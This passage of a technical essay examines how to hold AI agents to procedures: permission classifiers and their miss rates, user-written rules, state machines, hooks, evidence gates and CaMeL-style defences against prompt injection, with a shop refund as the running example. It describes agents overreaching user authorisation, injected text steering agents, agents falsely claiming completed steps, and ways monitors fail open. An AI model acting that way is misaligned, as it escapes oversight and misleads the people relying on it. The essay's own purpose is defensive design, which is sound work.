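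The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also leaves out the results of tool calls, because injected text usually arrives there. When a session enters auto mode, the harness suspends broad allow rules, such as the one for "python", which would otherwise let dangerous commands skip the check. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the harness stops the agent and brings in the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, interactive terminal sessions on every plan have started in auto mode by default since version 2.1.283.

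Anthropic reports that the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of "overeager" ones, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The 0.4% is based on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, so it is fairly precise for people who work as they do. The 17% is based on only 52 real actions, of which the classifier missed about nine, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. All 52 were refused by an employee or flagged later, so the set leaves out any overeager actions that everyone overlooked. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

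The second look accounts for part of the 17% miss rate. The quick check alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, which would have brought back many of the interruptions that auto mode was supposed to remove. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully.

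OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. In an illustrative sample from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, and the agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the 7 rejections, so it stopped for the user 3 times instead of 720. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in testing, but OpenAI used synthetic test cases because its real traffic contained too few dangerous ones.

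An outside test gives much worse results. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) checked three products on actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, then repeated the check with an explicit statement of the scope of the authorisation:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions tested | Missed | Missed with scope statement | Authorised actions blocked | Blocked with scope statement |
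|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The sets are small, and the results can shift between comparisons. Elsewhere in the same paper, Claude Code's checker missed 10 of the 24 actions, or 42%. These rates also don't estimate how often the checkers fail in daily use, but they suggest that the 17% depends heavily on which actions Anthropic collected.

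They also support its diagnosis that consent is the hard part. Using a stronger model from the same company didn't reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the product blocks an action when it gets no answer. Wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134 of 224 authorised actions. Stating clearly what the user had authorised reduced both kinds of error. For the shop's programmers, "delete my local branches that I have already merged" is therefore a safer request than "clean up old branches".

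### When users write the rules

Prompts can tire people and classifiers can misread their wishes, so people could instead decide in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this approach in August 2026 with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond the assigned tasks. For instance, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass and to read the user's bank transactions.

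One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions a model referred to them. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| | Approve every action | Model review | Own rules |
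|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approval rate when a prompt showed overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After correction for multiple comparisons, their gap with the group that approved every action remains significant, but their gap with the model-review group does not. Yan added participants to the own-rules group late in the study, which weakens the random assignment, but the gaps were slightly larger among participants recruited earlier.

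The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. An "ask" rule leaves the decision until the prompt appears, and when prompted, participants approved two-thirds of the overreach. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group. It is unclear why they approved more often than the other groups did. They reported feeling just as much in control.

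Fatigue probably isn't the main explanation, because the session took about 11 minutes. In the model-review group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the user, so a person approved every one that ran. Some of those people may have liked the idea. In the own-rules group, 31 participants saw a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight, and all of them agreed to it. Yan counts this as overreach because the task didn't call for it, but a user who knowingly accepts an unrequested favour hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The money and the bank account were also imaginary, and people may be more careful with their own.

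Every attempt to read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without interfering with the assigned tasks. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for this category, and 23 chose "ask". But they couldn't have known in advance that every attempt would be overreach, and in the other categories "never" blocked useful work 11 times. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to a recipient the user has approved several times while still asking about new recipients.

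## Holding an agent to a procedure with code

Unlike a fixed limit, an enforced workflow can make the refund tool available at the right moment. Developers build these workflows either by having ordinary code run the whole procedure and call the model at set points, or by letting the model choose each action while gates check its choices.

When Anthropic distinguished workflows from agents in December 2024, it advised developers that code-driven workflows are more predictable on well-defined tasks, while agents suit open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. An agent with gates falls in between because it chooses its own steps but can't pass certain points until required steps are complete.

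### Code that calls the model

Anthropic describes several patterns for the code-driven design. In prompt chaining, each model call works on the output of the previous one, and code can check the output between calls. For example, code can check that an outline meets set criteria before the next call writes the document. In routing, a first call classifies the request, and code sends it to a branch with its own instructions and tools. Code can also run a loop in which one call writes a draft and another criticises it.

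The shop could combine chaining and routing:

1. A model call labels the customer's message as a general question, a refund request or a technical problem.
2. Code sends refund requests to the only branch that can pay out.
3. Code collects the customer's details and calls the identity service.
4. Code compares the delivery date with the promised date and, above $100, waits for a manager.
5. Code issues the refund.
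6. A model call writes the email.

The model can't skip the identity check here because code determines when it runs. The model can still mislabel a message and send a refund request to the wrong branch, which annoys the customer but costs the shop no money.

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that code should control any task with a known structure. In its example, an agent has to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. A model that runs this loop itself may fetch the first page twice, miss the fifth or stop early. A three-line code loop visits every page exactly once and calls the model only to summarise. Better prompts and stronger models make these mistakes rarer, but the risk of making one still grows over a long task.

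Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026), in *RunAgent*, report the same weakness. Models told to do something for every item in a set usually did it for only some. RunAgent therefore lets people write plans in ordinary language with a few keywords, such as IF, GOTO and FORALL, and an interpreter turns FORALL into a separate step for each item. The result is still not fully deterministic, because a model extracts the list of items and judges whether each IF condition holds. After repeated failures, the system also accepts the model's own answer so that the plan can finish.

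That also limits Qi and colleagues' argument. Their programs can let the model choose the next stage, and the code then follows that choice exactly, even if it is wrong. They also concede that exploratory work with no known stages, such as open-ended research, may go better with the model in charge.

Keeping the procedure in code also shortens the model's input. In the design from Qi and colleagues, each call's input contains the chain of calls that led to it and brief summaries of finished ones, so its length depends on how deeply the calls are nested rather than how many steps have run. Summarizing can drop details, as compaction does, but it doesn't affect rules that exist only in the program.

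The evidence comes from a computer-use agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which completed 86.8% of tasks in three areas of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work, within 15 steps. The best system listed for comparison completed 80.4%, and Sonnet 4.6 on its own 72.1%, both with up to 100 steps. The two comparison scores come from a public leaderboard, not from matched runs, so some of the gain may be due to other differences between the systems. The benchmark measures task success, not whether the agent followed a required procedure.

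### The refund policy as a state machine

A state machine has a set of states, a starting state and a list of transitions. Each transition names an action and a guard, a condition that must hold before the machine moves to the next state. The shop's policy needs five states:

| State | Call | Guard | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | verify_identity | The identity service reports a match | Verified |
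| Verified | check_order | The order is this customer's and arrived late | Order checked |
| Order checked | issue_refund | The amount is at most $100 | Refunded |
| Order checked | request_approval | The approvals system records a manager's approval | Approved |
| Approved | issue_refund | The amount is no more than the manager approved | Refunded |

The agent can reply to the customer or pass the case to a colleague in any state. The harness can run an identity check and inspect the result before it changes the state, but it must test the guard on a refund before issuing it.

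Suppose a customer writes that order 5512 came six days late and that a manager has already agreed to refund the full $140. One run might go like this:

1. The agent believes the message and calls issue_refund for $140. The state is Unverified, which has no refund transition, so the harness refuses and replies that the agent must verify the customer first.
2. The agent asks for an email address and postcode, then calls verify_identity. The details match, and the state becomes Verified.
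3. The agent calls check_order. The order belongs to this customer and was late, so the state becomes Order checked.
4. The agent tries the refund again. The harness refuses because the amount is above $100 and the approvals system has no record of an approval.
5. The agent calls request_approval, and the run pauses. A manager approves $140, and the state becomes Approved.
6. The agent calls issue_refund a third time, and the payment goes through. A fourth call would fail, because no refund transition leaves the Refunded state.

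The agent made two mistakes and neither cost the shop anything.

This machine still has a flaw. After the agent has checked order 5512, nothing in the table stops it from refunding order 5513. The harness has to remember which order it checked, and giving every order its own set of states would be unmanageable. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, avoids this problem by storing the state in variables and writing each transition as a guarded command, which pairs a condition with an update. For the shop's refund tool, it might be:

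```
issue_refund(order, amount)
  when  customer_verified
        and order = checked_order
        and (amount <= 100 or amount <= approved[order])
        and not refunded[order]
  then  refunded[order] := true
```

This single rule covers any number of orders. If the customer asks about a second order halfway through, the agent has to check that order before it can refund it.

### Three systems built on states and rules

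A state machine can also direct the model. *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a model a different short instruction in each state. To answer a question about a database, the code first lists the tables, and the model then explores them, writes a query and verifies the answer. If the database returns an error, the code moves to an error state with its own instructions. Some transitions depend on matching text in the output, and others on a model's judgement.

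With GPT-3.5, a standard prompt with worked examples solved 50.7% of the tasks, a prompt rewritten to describe the better procedure solved 57.7%, and the state machine solved 63.7%. With GPT-4, the rewritten prompt did slightly worse than the standard one, while the state machine did 9 points better. The state machine also cost about a fifth to a quarter as much as the standard prompt, mainly because its instructions were shorter. Both models are out of date, so current ones may not show gains of the same size.

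A flow chart that controls a whole conversation becomes awkward when people go off topic. If a patient booking a hospital appointment stops to ask about a medical condition, the developer needs a path out of the booking and another back in, at every point where this could happen. *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the model run the conversation and gives each tool a list of preconditions. The agent can't search for appointments until it has checked the department, and can't check the department until it has checked the hospital. The agent can still answer an unrelated question at any time.

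FlowAgent uses two controllers in each turn. The first lists the unavailable steps for the model before it chooses one, and the second blocks the chosen step if its preconditions haven't been met. Some replies also have preconditions, so the agent can't announce the result of a booking before calling the booking tool, even if the user demands it. The shop could use such a precondition to stop its agent from telling customers about refunds it never issued.

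The advance hints may matter as much as the refusals. On one set of conversations with wandering users, removing the refusals lowered the success rate from 57.3% to 55.7%, and removing the hints as well lowered it to 43.8%. On another set, removing the refusals alone lowered it from 16.7% to 8.3%. These scores measure how often users got what they wanted, not how often the gates prevented a violation.

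*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines each rule separately, with an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. One rule, triggered by a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and asks the user to confirm if not. A response can also stop the agent, have the model re-examine its plan or run another action automatically.

### Hooks, stages and approvals

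A developer can add gates to an existing agent with hooks. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, a Claude Code hook that runs before a tool call receives the tool's name, its arguments and a session identifier. The shop's hook could use the identifier to look up the current state. It can then deny the call, ask the user, or allow the call without the usual prompt. When several hooks return different decisions, Claude Code applies the most restrictive one, and a hook's approval doesn't override a deny rule.

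A hook script blocks a call by ending with a particular exit code. If it crashes with a different one, the action usually proceeds unless the developer has set the hook to block on failure. This default is dangerous because an unapproved refund could go through if the shop's hook crashed when it couldn't reach the approvals system. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite, a fail-safe default. A hook also runs only for the tools it covers, so one that covers the file-editing tools misses changes the agent makes by other means. Anthropic therefore suggests an additional check of the whole project at the end of each turn.

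Another hook runs when the agent is about to finish. It can keep the agent from stopping and return a reason, which becomes the agent's next instruction. A programmer could use it to run a project's tests and keep the agent working until they pass. For work without tests, a model can judge whether the work is complete.

Some workflows begin with a planning phase in which the agent can read but not write. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent calls a tool when its plan is ready, and the harness prompts the user for approval. A developer can write a hook that approves every plan automatically, which keeps the planning phase but removes the human check.

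The shop's larger refunds need an approval that the agent can't give itself. When Claude Code runs without a user present, a hook can defer a tool call. This ends the turn but saves the call, so other software can get a manager's decision and then resume the session. The approval record should include the order and the amount, or an approval for one refund could be used for another. Asking a manager about every small refund would risk approval fatigue.

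Older workflow software already had rules about who may approve what. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) notes that BPMN, the dominant notation for business processes, works well for procedures that people carry out but has no built-in way to represent autonomous agents or disagreements between them. It proposes a language for software development that controls authority as well as the order of steps and keeps the producer and reviewer roles separate.

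### Evidence that a step took place

A gate does not enforce a step if the agent can open it just by claiming to have done the work. In a January 2026 post, DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, complains that coding agents skip steps in their own plans and that rule files "just add text". It recommends having the agent write the plan in a file, then test and tick off each step before starting the next. This may well help, but it is still a natural-language rule, because nothing stops the agent from ticking a box without running the test.

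*StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps two records of progress. The agent records what it claims to have done, and a separate program, the orchestrator, keeps the official state, which the agent can't change. After each stage, a validator checks for the files the work should have produced. If any are missing, the orchestrator reruns the stage with a list of them, and after a set number of failures it stops the whole job. Each stage uses a fresh agent that has only that stage's instructions and tools, so it can't skip ahead.

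StateGate was tested on a security audit with one hidden flaw. For comparison, an agent also ran the audit in an ordinary gated workflow, which relied on the agent's own report that a stage was complete. That agent produced 25,232 readable source files but analysed only 19 of them and missed the flaw. With StateGate, the agent produced 178 files, analysed them all and found the flaw. The result illustrates the problem, but a single task can't show how common it is.

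Huang and colleagues also give a formula for the chance that an agent completes all m required steps, if each check has a probability δ of failing:

φ = (1 − δ)ᵐ.

If the checks never fail, φ is 1 however long the context is, and the paper presents this as a proof that gates are immune to long contexts. But the result depends on the failure rate, δ. With a δ of 1% and 20 steps, φ is only about 82%. A file's existence also doesn't show that the agent did the work properly. The paper concedes only that gates make fabricating evidence more laborious.

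For the shop, a match sent directly from the identity service to the harness is better evidence. The harness should set the state to Verified when it receives that match, and the agent should have no tool for setting the state itself. In a coding project, passing tests are good evidence only if the agent can't edit the tests.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

Injected text can still influence every choice that the gates permit. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, prevents untrusted text from choosing the steps at all. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

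1. A "privileged" model reads only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from an email or a web page, the interpreter passes the text to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and returns only a value, such as an address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call.

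Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a group chat and send him the time of a meeting. An attacker who posts in the chat can't add a step that forwards private files, because the plan already exists and the privileged model never sees the post. The attacker might still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. But the address's label shows that it came from an untrusted source, so a policy can refuse to send anything to it.

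*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo while agents completed a comparable share of tasks. This protection makes agents less flexible, because the plan can branch on a value it reads but can't include a kind of step that nobody anticipated. If Alice's to-do list turns out to require a Slack message, a plan written before anyone read the list won't include that step.

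Like Progent's generated policies, CaMeL relies on the request being trustworthy, so the shop would have to write the plan from its own procedure and treat the customer's message as untrusted data. Qi and colleagues also object that in all designs that separate planning from execution, a model still writes the plan. If the model leaves out the identity check, the system will carry out the plan without it.

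Nikolaou and colleagues address this by checking the plan before any tool runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a state machine and uses a model checker, a program that examines every path through it, to test rules written in temporal logic. Two of the shop's rules might be:

- AG(refund → identity_checked)
- AG(refund → AF email_sent)

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". The first rule forbids a refund without an earlier identity check, and the second requires an email to the customer at some point after a refund. If the plan breaks a rule, the checker returns a path that breaks it, and the privileged model uses that path to repair the plan. CaMeLoT doesn't calculate how many times a loop will run, so it considers every possible number and sometimes rejects a safe plan.

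### What a gate can guarantee

The two temporal rules differ in a way that matters for every gate. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program when it is about to break a policy. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which say that something bad never happens. If P is the set of acceptable runs, P is a safety property when every unacceptable run σ has a finite beginning that no continuation τ can redeem:

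σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P.

Here σ[..i] means the first i steps of the run. Once a run refunds an unverified customer, no later step can make it acceptable, so a gate can enforce the identity rule. If a run has issued a refund but not yet sent the email, the agent might still send it, so there is no step at which the monitor could detect a violation of the email rule.

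Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver it. Similarly, the shop's harness could block every action after a refund except the email, but the agent could still end the session without sending it. Passing the refusal back to the agent, as most harnesses do, often helps in practice but doesn't enlarge the set of rules that a monitor can guarantee.

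Deadlines don't solve the problem. "Reply within an hour" is a safety property because a missed deadline can't be undone, but the monitor can't stop time from passing.

Refusing too much never breaks a safety property either, so a gate that blocked every refund would comply with the identity rule, the lateness rule and the $100 rule. Schneider's result also implies that monitors used together enforce all of their policies at once, so the shop can write and test a separate gate for each rule.

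A monitor can guarantee more if it can do more than refuse actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can also hold back a program's actions and insert actions of their own. Such a monitor can report success to the program for each action while holding it back, then release the whole series once it is complete and acceptable, much as a database commits a transaction. The shop's harness could hold each refund until the agent has also written the email, then release both.

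This works only for actions that can wait. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. Similarly, the shop's agent can't verify a customer while the harness is holding back the question it needs to ask. A monitor may also be unable to insert an action itself, for instance because it lacks the required secret key.

Some of the designs already described have this extra power. AgentSpec can run an action in response to an event, and code that drives the whole procedure can send the email itself. If the agent finishes without writing a message, the shop could send a standard one, so the customer would get a message, though not necessarily a kind one. An end-of-task hook is weaker, because it can keep the agent running but can't make it succeed. A model-based hook in Claude Code can therefore mark a condition as impossible and let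 the agent stop, and StateGate stops after a set number of retries.

Unlike Schneider's monitors, CaMeLoT has the whole plan in advance, so it can check that the plan includes a required action. But it checks only the plan, so if the email service is down when the plan runs, the customer still gets no email.

### From policy to code

A gate can make the wrong decision if its code expresses the wrong policy or has recorded the wrong state. Schneider requires that the monitored program can't write to the monitor's state and that the monitor observes every relevant action. The second condition is harder to meet. A rule against sending messages, for example, works only if the developer has identified every way to send one, including some "buried deep" in the system. Similarly, the shop's agent might be able to compensate a customer with store credit, a discount code or a free replacement, and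 a gate on the refund tool wouldn't detect any of these.

The translation can also go wrong when the code does exactly what the developer wrote. Suppose the guard for a late parcel tests whether the delivery date is after the promised date. A parcel that never arrived has no delivery date, so the test fails and the harness refuses the refund, even though this customer deserves it more than one whose parcel came late. A person or a model reading "refund only orders that arrived late" might have noticed the problem, but the guard would refuse every such customer until somebody changed the code.

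Having a model write the rules doesn't remove this risk. Wang, Poskitt and Sun had o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, write AgentSpec rules to keep household robots from doing dangerous things. When the rules flagged a danger, they were right 95.6% of the time, but they caught only 71.0% of the dangers. A newer model would probably miss fewer, but someone still has to check for missing rules, because they produce no error message.

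Developers can test a gate more directly than a sentence in a prompt. They can replay cases it should refuse and cases it should allow, and ordinary code will give the same answer every time. StateGate automates part of this by tampering with sample evidence and checking that each gate then reports a failure, which exposes gates that would let anything through. The shop should also test whether the gate blocks valid refunds, by running it on past refunds that staff rightly approved.

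## What enforced workflows cost, and whether stronger models need them

Someone has to write a workflow, keep it up to date and decide how it handles unexpected requests. This takes the most work when code scripts the whole procedure, because the code needs a next step for everything a customer might ask.

### One customer, two requests

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a parcel that came six days late and, because she has moved, asks the shop to send her other order to her new address. In the scripted version of the shop's workflow, the routing step sends her message to the refund branch. That branch refunds her but has no tool for changing an address, so the other order goes to her old home.

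The shop could add a branch for "refund and address change", but other combinations would need branches too. With n kinds of request there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, which is 3 for two kinds and 31 for five. Splitting the message into separate requests and running one procedure for each would be better because it stops the branches from multiplying, but the procedures can still affect each other. If the shop pays some refunds by cheque, a thief who gets through the identity check could change the address and then ask for a cheque. Each procedure would correctly allow its own step, so the shop needs another rule for the combination. With ten procedures, the shop would have 45 pairs to check for problems like this.

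An agent with gates serves the honest customer better. It has both tools, verifies her once and handles the two requests in whatever order makes sense. The developer still has to foresee the cheque fraud, but not every combination of requests customers might send. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) makes a related criticism, that workflows written in advance usually end up generic because they have to work for all edge cases.

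### Upkeep

Harnesses also need maintenance when the model changes. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe spending weeks adapting Cursor's harness to each new model. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to edit files in different formats, and a model makes more mistakes with an unfamiliar format. Each added model or feature also gives the harness more possible states, and so more places for bugs.

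*The importance of Agent Harness in 2026* reports that the agent company Manus reworked its harness five times in six months and that LangChain redesigned a research agent three times in a year. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) calls the harness a debt that most teams don't budget for.

Most of this work is meant to help the model perform well, not to check what it does. The shop's identity gate reads a record from the identity service, so the shop has no reason to rewrite the gate for a new model, though it would for a new refund policy or a new way to pay customers.

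### The case for removing structure

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, observes from 70 years of AI research that researchers often build their own knowledge into their systems. He writes that this always helps in the short term, but later stops helping and can even hold back progress. In his account, the breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which applies more computing power to search and learning. In chess, many researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed a similar course twenty years later.

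In *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks*, Zunic applies this to agents. Zunic co-founded Browser Use, whose agents operate web browsers. Zunic argues that planning modules and verification layers "freeze assumptions about how intelligence should work", and that training then makes those assumptions wrong. A developer can't anticipate every case, while the model has learned from millions of examples. Browser Use's first agents had thousands of lines of such code, and every experiment "fought the framework". The company threw the code away, gave the model almost complete control of the browser, and planned to add restrictions only afterwards.

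Zunic reports no measurements. Agents in the simplest loop stopped too early, so Browser Use added a tool that they must call to declare their task complete.

### What developers removed

The most detailed account comes from an Anthropic developer who built a harness for writing whole applications. A planner agent expanded a short request into a specification, a second agent built one feature at a time in "sprints", and an evaluator agent clicked through the running program and could fail a sprint. With Claude Opus 4.5, the harness cost over 20 times as much to run as a single agent. But it wrote a game-making program that produced a working game, whereas the game from the single agent's program didn't respond to the controls.

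The developer then removed the parts of the harness that newer models no longer needed. An earlier harness had restarted the agent with an empty context window, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work as it approached the limit. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the developer removed the restarts. Opus 4.6 could build for over two hours without sprints, so the developer removed those too. The developer kept the planner, because the agent built less ambitious programs without it, and kept the evaluator, but ran it after the build instead of after every sprint. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to make, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record.

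The developer first cut the harness back radically, but the result did not match the original, and the developer was unsure which parts mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better, but the evidence is one person's judgement of a few programs, with no score for the harness before and after each cut.

Other accounts contain more numbers, though not always for the change in question:

- Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on coding evaluations. These were natural-language rules, such as one against long comments, and not gates.
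- Cursor's harness used to show the agent its code errors after every edit, enlarge its file reads when it asked for too few lines, and limit how many tools it could call in one turn. Most such measures from late 2024 are gone. Heule and Katz describe careful testing on real users but give no figure for these removals.
- Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* describes an agent that answers questions by querying company data. The company replaced its specialised tools with a single shell, and the success rate rose from 80% to 100%. The limits on such an agent then have to come from its sandbox and credentials.

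### Simple and elaborate harnesses on the same model

Results are less consistent in comparisons that hold the model fixed. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested ten open-weight models in both a minimal harness and OpenCode, a full commercial-style harness. On 300 software issues, OpenCode's lead shrank from 6.0 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With DeepSeek's models, the lead was small for the weakest, larger in the middle and almost zero for the strongest (34.3% to 33.7%).

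The trend reversed on larger tasks, where models had to recreate an entire program. Only the newest models consistently benefited from the elaborate harness. On the full set of 200 such tasks, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7. Hu and colleagues also tested individual parts of the harness. File tools and subagents designed for the task helped both of the strongest models, while general-purpose subagents and context compression made both worse.

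Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before collecting data that the strongest models would depend less on their harness (also called a "scaffold"). The experiment compared a simple loop with two designs that plan first, using five models on 139 general research questions. The prediction failed. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points between harnesses, more than either smaller Claude model's, while GPT-5.5's varied by 6. The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other two designs, and Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which may have made a separate planning step more valuable.

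Simple designs can also outperform complex ones. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) tested agents on scientific research tasks, and a minimal harness scored higher than Claude Code, which scored 62.2% with the same model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, concludes that complexity doesn't predict effectiveness.

There may also be a limit to how much of a harness's work a model can do on its own. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model able to carry out every step of a harness may be unable to represent the whole computation by itself. The result applies to models of a given size, so a larger successor might be able to.

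### Structure that helps and structure that guarantees

The usual reply to Zunic's argument is that structure serves two purposes. Some structure compensates for a model's weaknesses, such as the restarts that kept Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early, and can become useless when the model improves. Other structure, such as the shop's identity gate, guarantees that a required check takes place. Sutton's lesson is about how to make systems capable. It doesn't cover the shop's $100 limit, which is a rule the shop chose rather than a theory of how to think, so no amount of computing power would discover it.

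Anthropic has removed a good deal of structure, and its *Agent Harness Design* (2026) advises developers to keep asking what they can stop doing. But it still keeps security and cost controls in the harness, and suggests asking users to confirm actions that are hard to reverse. Salesforce has added structure. It says that in its earlier customer-service product the model made every decision, with "no guaranteed path through the workflow". The company now separates fixed steps from the model's reasoning. One of its executives told Salesforce Ben, a trade site, that 90% consistency isn't acceptable in finance or healthcare. Salesforce sells a product that solves this problem, but banks do need more than 90% consistency.

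A developer also needs different evidence to safely remove each of the two kinds of structure. A modest number of runs can show whether a part raises average performance, but will probably miss the rare cases in which a gate matters. If an agent breaks a rule in none of n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its violation rate is roughly 3/n. The shop would need about 300 clean runs to rule out a rate above 1%, and about 30,000 to rule out one above 0.01%. These figures assume that future customers resemble the tested ones, but an attacker will try to behave differently.

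Most of the removals fit this distinction, but some evidence complicates it:

- Structure that helps a model doesn't simply become obsolete. Anthropic's evaluator became unnecessary for easier programs and stayed useful for harder ones, and in the tests by Hu and colleagues the strongest models gained most from the elaborate harness on the biggest jobs.
- A part's form doesn't reveal its purpose. Cursor's cap on tool calls looks like a safety limit, but it was there because older models chose their context badly.
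- One removal did touch safety. Anthropic explains that it had given Claude Code unusually strong instructions partly to avoid disasters such as deleted files. Coding evaluations could easily miss a small rise in such accidents.
- Developers sometimes trade a guarantee for convenience. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model judges shell commands, can reduce the need for dedicated tools with their own checks. It recommends this only where users trust the general direction of the work.

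None of these developers describes removing a gate like the shop's and then counting violations. The benchmarks don't provide this evidence either, because they score finished tasks. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, observes that businesses need safety structure that benchmarks don't measure. The claim that gates remain useful therefore rests mainly on the argument about rare failures. I think that argument is sound, though a gate becomes less useful as violations get rarer. If the shop issues 100,000 refunds a year and the violation rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, expected violations fall from 1,000 to 10.

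A better model gives the shop a reason to delete the router and the scripted branches and let the agent handle the refund and the new address together. The gates on the two tools can stay. The branches caused most of the problems with unforeseen requests, so deleting them removes those problems too.

### Workflows that the model writes

Claude Code offers a middle course called dynamic workflows, in which the model writes a script for each task and ordinary code runs it. Anthropic introduced them because an agent doing a long job in one context window may stop early (for example, after 35 of 50 items in a security review), overrate its own work or lose track of the original goal.

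Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives a short example that checks a website's code for missing login checks:

1. The user describes the task, and Claude writes a script in JavaScript.
2. Depending on the settings, Claude Code shows the user the planned phases and asks for approval. The user can also read the script itself.
3. The script starts one subagent to list the relevant files.
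4. A loop starts another subagent for each file on the list.
5. The script collects the results and returns them to the main conversation.

The script can access files and run commands only through its subagents, whose tool calls go through the same permission checks and sandbox as any others. The script controls what runs next and stores the intermediate results, so the model can't drop the loop halfway through. A user can save a working script and run it again.

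The runtime, the program that executes the script, guarantees that the steps run as written. It also enforces a limit of 1,000 subagents per run. A separate "size guideline" is only advice to the model about how many subagents to use.

The runtime doesn't guarantee that the script is right. In the login example, a model makes the list of files, so the loop will skip any file missing from that list. If a subagent fails permanently, its result is empty, and the last line of the sample script discards empty results. The final report could then omit a file without any warning. A script can require a subagent to answer in a set format, which ensures that the answer has the right fields but not that it is true.

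The same weakness would matter more at the shop if the script left out the identity check. Qi and colleagues saw this risk in any plan a model writes. The approval prompt helps only if somebody reads the script and notices the omission. In auto mode the prompt appears only at the first launch, and some settings skip it entirely. A manager also can't approve a refund through the script mid-run, because a run pauses for the user only to ask for tool permissions. Anthropic suggests splitting such a job into separate workflows, with the sign-off between them.

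One way Claude Code keeps the model from authorising its own actions is that, in auto mode, the classifier that reviews a subagent's actions doesn't treat the script's instructions as a request from the user. The shop's gates would add a firmer limit, because the gate on the refund tool checks the identity record whether a person, a model or a script chose the step. The model could write a new procedure for every unusual customer and still be unable to refund an unverified one.

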